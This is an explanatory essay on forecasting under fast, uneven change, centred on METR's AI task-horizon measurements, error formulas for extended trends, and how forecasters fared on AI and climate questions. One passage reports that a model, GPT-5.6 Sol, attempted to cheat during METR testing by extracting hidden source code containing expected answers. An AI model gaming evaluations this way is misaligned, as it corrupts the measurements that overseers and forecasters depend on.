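# Forecasting under compressed timeframes: why fast, uneven change is hard to predict and which methods remain usable

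## What does it mean to forecast under a compressed timeframe?

Forecasting means stating in advance how likely an event is, or what range a quantity will fall in, so that people can later check how good the forecast was. A timeframe is compressed when events leave the forecaster less calendar time than usual. This can happen when a lot changes within each year, when a consequence soon follows the first sign of it, or when some parts of a development move ahead of others that the outcome depends on. Epidemics, energy technology and economic crises provide examples, as does artificial intelligence, where some measured abilities have doubled within months.

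### The basic terms

A forecast in this sense must be specific enough to score. It can give the probability of an event, such as "There is a 70% chance that the regulator approves this drug by 31 December", or a range, such as an 80% chance that sales will be between 10,000 and 14,000. "AI will change medicine" doesn't qualify, because nobody can score it. Written rules, called resolution criteria, determine whether a forecast came true.

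The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Lead time is the time people need to notice a signal, decide on a response, and put it in place. If a city's lead time for a flood wall is three years, a river forecast with a one-year horizon comes too late for the city to build the wall, however accurate the forecast is.

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. If a quantity stands at x₀ today and doubles every d months, then after h months it stands at

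x(h) = x₀ · 2^(h/d)

The exponent h/d is the number of doublings within the forecast horizon, and it matters more than h or d alone. A two-year forecast of something that doubles every two years covers the same amount of growth as a four-month forecast of something that doubles every four months.

One AI measure of this kind is the task horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) explains how METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates it. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve of the model's success probability against human completion time and finds the time at which that probability is 50%. The result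 describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, not how long the model works. The estimates are weakest for the longest tasks, because in January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimated times for the rest.

Growth of this sort is easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 to 2 is as far as 100 to 200. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a bend marks a change in the growth rate. The scale also lets forecasters convert uncertainty into time. METR estimated a 50% task horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower, or about 2.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the interval spans about 15 months of growth. Two analysts who took opposite ends of the interval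 would therefore disagree about the technology's current level by more than a year of growth.

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 12 of the last 60 rockets of one type failed, someone who knows nothing else about the next launch should start from a 20% chance of failure. That estimate is less reliable if the next rocket differs from the earlier ones, for example by having a new engine.

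Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. It is a weaker virtue than it sounds, since a person who quotes the base rate for every case can be perfectly calibrated and still no help in telling one case from another. The Brier score rewards both qualities. For each question it takes the stated probability p, subtracts the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference, and averages over all N questions:

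Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Here is an invented forecaster with four questions:

| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | happened | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | happened | 0.09 |
| C | 70% | did not happen | 0.49 |
| D | 20% | did not happen | 0.04 |

The errors sum to 0.63, which gives a score of about 0.16. Another forecaster who leaned the same way but claimed certainty each time (100%, 100%, 100%, 0%) would be right on three questions out of four and score 0.25, no better than answering 50% to everything. But four questions provide almost no evidence about calibration. One of the two events given a 70% chance happened, which fits a careful forecaster and an overconfident one equally well. Telling them apart takes dozens of resolved questions, and on a ten-year question about a fast-moving technology,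 the score comes too late to be useful.

### Fast change, short warning, uneven speed

People who complain that things are moving too fast to predict may be describing any of three situations, each of which can occur without the others.

Fast change means more change per calendar year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computing power used in notable frontier AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every five and a half months. Speed alone did not make this growth unpredictable. The rate has held on average for fifteen years, so a forecaster can extend the trend and use it to plan years ahead. The rate over short periods is less certain. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval on annual growth runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

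Short warning means little time between a signal and its consequence, and it can occur without any technological acceleration. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasted about thirteen days. Nuclear weapons and missiles were already familiar and changed little in that fortnight, but leaders had little time to decide. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks" (quoted in MacAskill and Moorhouse). This is a participant's judgement about a course nobody took, so it proves little about what would have happened. It does illustrate why warning time matters relative to the lead time of the people who must respond.

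Uneven speed means that some parts of a development accelerate while others keep their old pace. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the final-stage trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was possibly in part because a rule required the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The rule can explain only about half of the gap. The case illustrates uneven speed without short warning, because the notice period was public knowledge. A forecaster who judged the date of the first injections by the pace of the laboratories would have been too early, and could have added at least two weeks to the estimate by looking up the procedure.

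### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine all three conditions in a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries, technologies and political changes of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people first walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes of that time to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

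MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology can accelerate without everything else speeding up. People do not think, talk or learn ten times faster because laboratories do, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. If everything ran ten times faster, including voters, courts and forecasters, the same history would finish sooner, and a one-year forecast would be exactly as hard as a ten-year forecast had been. But for anything that stays at its old pace, a speed-up elsewhere is equivalent to being slowed down. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances over the century as it really did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of a normal waking day. Decisions get worse in that world because people have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

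The same asymmetry applies to forecasting. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law. In the compressed decade, twenty years' worth of technical change arrives between the first draft and the vote, so the drafters must foresee ten times as much change in the same two years. They are in the position of a legislature writing rules for the internet in the early 1980s.

The exercise assumes the tenfold speed-up in order to examine its consequences, so it provides no evidence about the future. Later in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse separately argue that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in ten years. That claim rests on estimates of how fast AI research effort will grow and how far slow experiments will hold it back, and a reader can reject those estimates while accepting everything about the drafters' problem.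 They expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

### A survey that was 21 months old on release

A less dramatic example is the delay in publishing forecasts. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that AI Impacts has run since 2016. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026) and the Czech technology site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The answers were about 21 months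 old by then.

METR's trend for task horizons over 2019 to 2025 has a doubling time of about seven months, so an age of 21 months equals three doublings, or growth by a factor of 2³ = 8. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months, which gives 21/4 = 5.25 doublings, or a factor of about 38. The table adds METR's other estimates from January 2026, which differ mainly in the year the fit begins.

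| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 21 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, 2019–2025, rounded | 3 | 8-fold |
| 196 days | METR, the same trend unrounded | 3.3 | almost 10-fold |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 4.9 | 29-fold |
| 4 months | Anthropic, recent pace | 5.25 | 38-fold |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 7.2 | about 145-fold |

Even rounding 196 days to seven months changes the answer by a fifth, because the error is in the exponent. The last row deserves the least trust because METR published a confidence interval for the trend since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but none for the trend since 2024, which must be based on fewer models.

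These factors describe how much one measure, built largely from software tasks, grew after the researchers had answered the survey. They do not measure the survey's error, because the delay would not have made a forecast less accurate if the respondent had correctly expected that growth. However, the evidence behind the answers went out of date. Nobody who answered in December 2024 could react to a surprise from 2025, and a reader in September 2026 could easily mistake the answers for a reaction to current systems.

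When AI is changing quickly, new evidence can arrive while a forecasting survey is still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants estimated the longest task horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to its measurements. People who responded after that could use evidence that earlier respondents did not have, so an average of all the answers combines forecasts made with different information.

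### Two standards that need no skill

An error of 20% may be excellent for one quantity and embarrassing for another, so a forecast needs something to beat. Two simple rules serve as the minimum. The no-change forecast predicts that the latest value will persist: x(h) = x₀. Trend extrapolation extends the past rate of change into the future, which for exponential growth gives the doubling formula again, x(h) = x₀ · 2^(h/d), with d taken from past data. Skill is then the share of the standard's error that a forecaster removes:

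skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / standard's error)

A value of zero means the forecast was no more accurate than repeating the last number or extending the trend in a straight line, and a negative value means it was less accurate.

METR's January estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes. (METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the January figures only illustrate the arithmetic here.) A no-change forecast for one year later is also 320 minutes. Trend extrapolation gives about 19 hours with the 196-day doubling time and roughly 90 hours with the 89-day doubling time. The trend forecast therefore depends on where the past data begin, and a fair comparison fixes that starting point before the outcome is known. Both trend forecasts also exceed 16 hours, the level beyond which METR calls measurements with its current tasks unreliable, so scoring forecasts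 on this question would first require a test that can measure longer time horizons.

Whether a no-change forecast or an extended trend is harder to beat depends on the series. When growth is steady, the extended trend is harder to beat, since anyone who expects some growth will usually beat the no-change forecast. After a trend break, which is a lasting change in the level or growth rate, the extended trend may do worse than the no-change forecast.

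## How does forecast error grow when change is fast?

A forecast that extends a past trend can be badly wrong even when the underlying growth rate never changes, because each year brings changes that past data can't predict and the forecaster has only an estimate of the growth rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how much error each source adds and checked the result against the cost records of 53 technologies. Their formula also helps in the harder case where the growth rate has recently changed and the forecaster must decide how much past data to use.

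### The error of an extended trend

Farmer and Lafond work with y, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, and assume that

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average change per year. The shock n(t) is each year's random departure from that average, normally distributed with mean zero and variance K². For solar panels, the estimates were μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. The price fell by about 10% in an average year, but falls of 22% or rises of 5% were not unusual.

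In a random walk with drift, shocks last. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. An ordinary regression line treats the same shortage as a temporary departure from a fixed trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift μ̂, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. Subtracting this forecast from the outcome leaves

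error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ future shocks contribute τK². An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ². The shocks behind the drift estimate all lie in the past and are independent of the future ones, so the two contributions add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the bracket represents accumulated surprises, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so the error from these surprises only doubles when the horizon quadruples. The τ²/m term represents error in the estimated drift. The forecaster repeats that error in every year of the forecast, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the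 data reach back, a wrong growth rate is a larger source of error than future surprises.

The table compares a window of four yearly changes with one of twenty. The last column shows the factor by which the cost would differ from the forecast at one standard deviation, using solar's K of 0.15.

| Data window | Horizon | τ + τ²/m | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | τ = 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.5-fold |
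| m = 20 | τ = 4 | 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 | 1.4-fold |
| m = 4 | τ = 12 | 12 + 36 = 48 | 2.8-fold |
| m = 20 | τ = 12 | 12 + 7.2 = 19.2 | 1.9-fold |

At four years the short window costs little. At twelve years, three quarters of its error variance comes from the misjudged drift.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K², then grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.12 for m = 20 and 3 for m = 4, so a forecaster with four yearly changes will tend to be overconfident as well as inaccurate.

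### What happened with 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. They started with 66 cost records, covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. Each forecast used only the last five yearly changes. They made forecasts from every possible starting year and for every horizon up to 20 years, 6,391 in total.

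The squared errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to correlated noise: a year of unusually fast improvement tends to precede another. Part of this may come from the records themselves, because averaging prices over each year can produce such a correlation even when the underlying shocks are independent. They let a share θ of each year's shock carry over into the next:

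yearly change = μ + v(t) + θ · v(t−1)

If K² still denotes the variance of the yearly changes, the error variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) · [(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

This is the original formula when θ = 0. The variance for m = 20 and τ = 12 rises from 19.2K² to about 35K² when θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. The correction matters most for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond used data up to 2013 to estimate a chance of about 5% that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Without the correlation, the same inputs give just over 1%.

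Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the observed errors, so the match between the predicted and observed overall size of those errors is weak evidence for the model. The match across 20 horizons at once is better evidence, since a single value of θ could easily have failed to fit them all. But a weighted average of θ estimated from the individual records was only 0.25, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. Their selection of records also makes the method look slightly better than it should. They judged improvement over each technology's full record, so the test could exclude a technology that improved for a while and then stalled, even though a forecaster at the time could not have known to exclude it.

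### Which years count after a trend break?

Forecast errors fell as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from 4 to 16 yearly changes, roughly as expected if each technology's growth rate stays constant. Some of the records contain trend breaks, but they were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts on average across all 53 technologies. That average is less reassuring for someone forecasting a single series that seems to have just changed pace.

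Suppose the drift changed by an amount Δ four years ago. A four-year window contains only the new rate, but estimates it from four noisy changes. A twenty-year window averages out more noise but mixes in sixteen years at the old rate, so its estimate is off by 16/20, or 0.8, of Δ. With independent shocks, the expected squared errors are

- four-year window: K²τ + τ² · K²/4
- twenty-year window: K²τ + τ² · (K²/20 + 0.64Δ²)

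The τ² multiplies everything that differs between the two lines, so the horizon affects how much the choice of window matters but not which window is better. The short window is better whenever Δ is greater than about 0.56K. For solar panels, this threshold is a change in drift of 0.084, which means the yearly fall in price would have to go from about 10% to about 17% before discarding the older data improved the forecast.

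The forecaster doesn't know Δ and has to estimate it by comparing the average of the last four years with the average of the sixteen before them. The standard error of that difference is √(K²/4 + K²/16), which is again 0.56K, so a break just large enough to justify dropping the old data is only one standard error in size. A conventional test at the 5% level would miss it about five times in six, so a forecaster who waits for a statistically significant result will often keep using an outdated growth rate. Reacting immediately is also risky, because chance alone produces an apparent break at least that large about one time in three when nothing has changed.

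A compromise can beat both. If Δ is half of K, an eight-year window has a smaller expected error than either four or twenty years, though choosing it well requires some idea of when the break happened. (Statisticians have developed other remedies, which a later section compares.)

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Progress that took two years at the old pace would now take between about 8½ and 16 months. The interval is wide partly because the faster period had lasted only a year. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent speedup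 comes from the years chosen for comparison.

### Three doubling times from one series

Estimates of how fast the task horizon is growing also depend on the window chosen. The doubling times that METR published in January 2026 are shorter when the data start later. Accelerating growth within the period would produce this pattern, but noise in the later measurements could too.

A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times Claude Opus 4.5's 50% task horizon of 320 minutes, or almost exactly five doublings away. Extending each trend from that starting point gives:

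| Data begin in | Doubling time | Task horizon after one year | 167 hours reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 1.2 years |

After one year, the highest projection is nearly five times the lowest. After two years, the lowest is about 70 hours and the highest is about 1,600, a 23-fold difference.

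These projections are illustrations, because the doubling times depend on more than AI progress. When METR enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The trend since 2019 also combines old and new measurements, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023.

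Even the trend since 2023 leaves forecasts uncertain. The confidence interval for its doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which implies a task horizon of 26 to 57 hours after one year. The horizon would reach one working month after 1.5 to 2.2 years.

### Wide levels, narrow dates

Fast growth makes it harder to forecast a quantity's level on a given day, but it can make it easier to forecast when the quantity will reach a given level. If a forecast gets the level wrong by some amount, its error in timing is the time the quantity takes to grow by that amount, which is shorter when growth is fast.

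Measurement error is the simplest example. METR estimated a task horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of about 3.7 doublings. If the task horizon doubles every 196 days, that span puts two years between the earliest and latest dates for reaching a given longer task length. The gap shrinks to 11 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

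Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger random shocks. Across their 53 records, Farmer and Lafond found that the yearly noise, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling by about 57% a year, and its yearly noise was almost as large as its yearly progress. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance, but they suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

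Suppose one technology's log cost falls by 0.05 a year and another's by 0.50, each with a window of 16 yearly changes. If we put this relationship into the error formula and ignore correlated noise, the slow technology's cost five years ahead will typically miss the forecast by a factor of 1.16, and the fast one's by a factor of 2.8. The slow technology should halve in cost after about 14 years, give or take 6, and the fast one after about 1.4 years, give or take 1. The fast technology's date is much less uncertain in years, but more uncertain as a share of the time remaining, at about 70% against 43% for the slow one.

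The advantage also depends on the target staying fixed. If the target changes from a working month to a working year of 2,000 hours, the time horizon has to double about 8.6 times from Opus 4.5's level, and the gap between the earliest and latest dates projected from METR's three trends grows from 1.5 years to 2.5.

### What later measurements add

METR (2026) traced the mistake in its January figures, which it corrected in March, to a penalty term in its curve-fitting procedure. The penalty made the curves slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% task horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

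Lowering the starting point by 20% delays the forecast date for reaching a working month by about nine weeks on the 196-day trend and four weeks on the 89-day trend. The correction also slows the trend slightly, because it lowers later values more than earlier ones.

Other reasonable choices of method change the estimate more. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model did very well on a handful of them. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowers the corrected estimate to 9 hours, even though this adds successes, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve. One of the method's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

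Results from a newer model favour faster growth but don't rule out the slowest of the three trends. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, 140 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, the 196-day trend gives about 9 hours by May, the 131-day trend 11 and the 89-day trend 16. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Mythos Preview reportedly reached at least 16 hours, the top of the range that METR can measure reliably. But if the true figure for Opus 4.5 was near the upper end of its interval, at 729 minutes, even the 196-day trend gives about 20 hours by May.

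Measurements after that became harder to use. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update for the quarter, again described the relevant abilities as increasingly hard to measure.

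Forecasters have therefore turned to indirect estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites one by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to put the task length of the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. That would be close to the 37 hours that the 131-day trend predicts for about a year after Opus 4.5, if Todd's figure also refers to 50% success. This is weak confirmation, because the estimate assumes that the past relationship between index scores and task horizons still holds in a range where METR has no reliable measurements. Naam rejects such estimates as a guide to real research work, where he finds that models manage far shorter tasks.

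## How have forecasters done on fast-moving questions, and why did they err?

The error formulas describe a forecaster who extends a trend mechanically, but most published forecasts about AI come from people using their judgement. Enough of those forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Between 2022 and 2026, broad panels of experts and skilled forecasters mostly expected AI to improve more slowly on tests than it did. However, some of the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and a few groups that were unusually optimistic about AI were nearly right or predicted too much progress. These results don't fit a simple tendency to underestimate fast change.

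### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on a relevant subject or superforecasters, people selected for high measured accuracy in earlier tournaments. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, which the institute analysed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

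The largest surprises were about AI. Forecasters predicted how well language models would score on three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

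| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The low probabilities are a problem here because all four events happened. A low probability is not a mistake in itself, since one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives 10% should happen.

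On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much (0.32 million tonnes) and experts 60 times as much (0.60 million).

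The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Knowledge or practice did help, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to about the 3rd percentile.

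Individual participants still failed to beat either the no-change forecast or an extended trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Using the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat the extended trend.

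A median removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. It could not have corrected the olympiad forecast, because most participants in both groups considered gold by 2025 unlikely.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey that the institute now also runs. In it, 339 experts from industry, academia and policy answer the same questions as superforecasters and members of the public. Because the panel's forecasts come due sooner, they can show whether people corrected for the surprises of 2022 to 2025.

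One early result suggests that they had not corrected enough. In November and December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change every quarter. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

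GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast within weeks, but the forecast was wrong by only three problems. A reader noted in a comment under the institute's post that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. The superforecasters also disagreed a good deal, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030, far above the median.

The panel's forecast of the longest task horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 is easier to interpret. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview during the survey. That result passed the public's forecast and was less than half an hour short of the other two, with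 more than seven months of the year left.

The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings and 255 days remained in the year when the survey opened. Seven months is also METR's average for 2019 to 2025. The faster trend, with a doubling time of four months, would have given 6.4 hours. The experts' median was therefore almost exactly what someone would get by extending the older trend and ignoring the faster one.

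Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast about 6 hours. In October 2026 he scored his own predictions and those of others, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the general public were furthest behind, with AI experts somewhat closer. Some of his examples concern the use of AI rather than its test scores:

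- Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd counts three of his own five formal forecasts as inside his stated range and two as much too slow. In one of the slow forecasts, he expected a top score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the other, he predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026. Todd gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 53% but doesn't name a problem set, so that figure may refer to different problems or a different model from the 33% above. His median revenue forecast for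 the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too optimistic.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had a public argument to defend: in March 2025 he had said that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His scores for others are still useful, because anyone can check them against the panel's published answers.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 asked a different group, AI researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. The organisers emailed 19,874 addresses. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to, as Portfolio notes.

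Researchers' combined forecast for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people has moved earlier in each survey round since 2016. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 round, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and the rounds had different respondents, so the pattern is only weak evidence that researchers were slow to adjust.

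The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than any of these revisions did. The 2024 respondents were also asked when machines could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2098. The two answers differ by 56 years, so neither can be a precise estimate.

Todd reports that the median researcher in the 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI had solved another, the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions.

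Other forecasters had been less sceptical than the researchers. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, based on only 17 people. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Reporters close to the subject had little warning either. Before OpenAI's claim, The Decoder wrote in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that the six remaining problems were as far out of reach for AI as for humans, and noted that OpenAI's Astra had failed to solve them.

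None of these forecasts has failed yet, because the claimed proof still awaits validation, which Todd thinks could take several years. Metaculus requires that an AI worked independently and that the proof be published in a peer-reviewed journal, while the expert panel's question also counts substantial help from an AI. A correct proof might therefore settle one question years before the other.

Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this progress, which he did in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast is weak evidence of Schmidt's judgement. When many people make many predictions, some will be right by luck, as the psychologist Philip Tetlock observed in a passage Sempere quotes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*.

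### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey by the AI Digest, an educational project about AI, produced different results. In it, 421 people forecast around the end of 2024 where AI would stand a year later. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting values in the first, second and fifth rows include OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was open.

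| Quantity | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
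| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast of public concern was about three times too high, while the revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. Part of the revenue error came from starting with an old figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct December total of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, the opposite of the errors people usually accuse AI enthusiasts of making.

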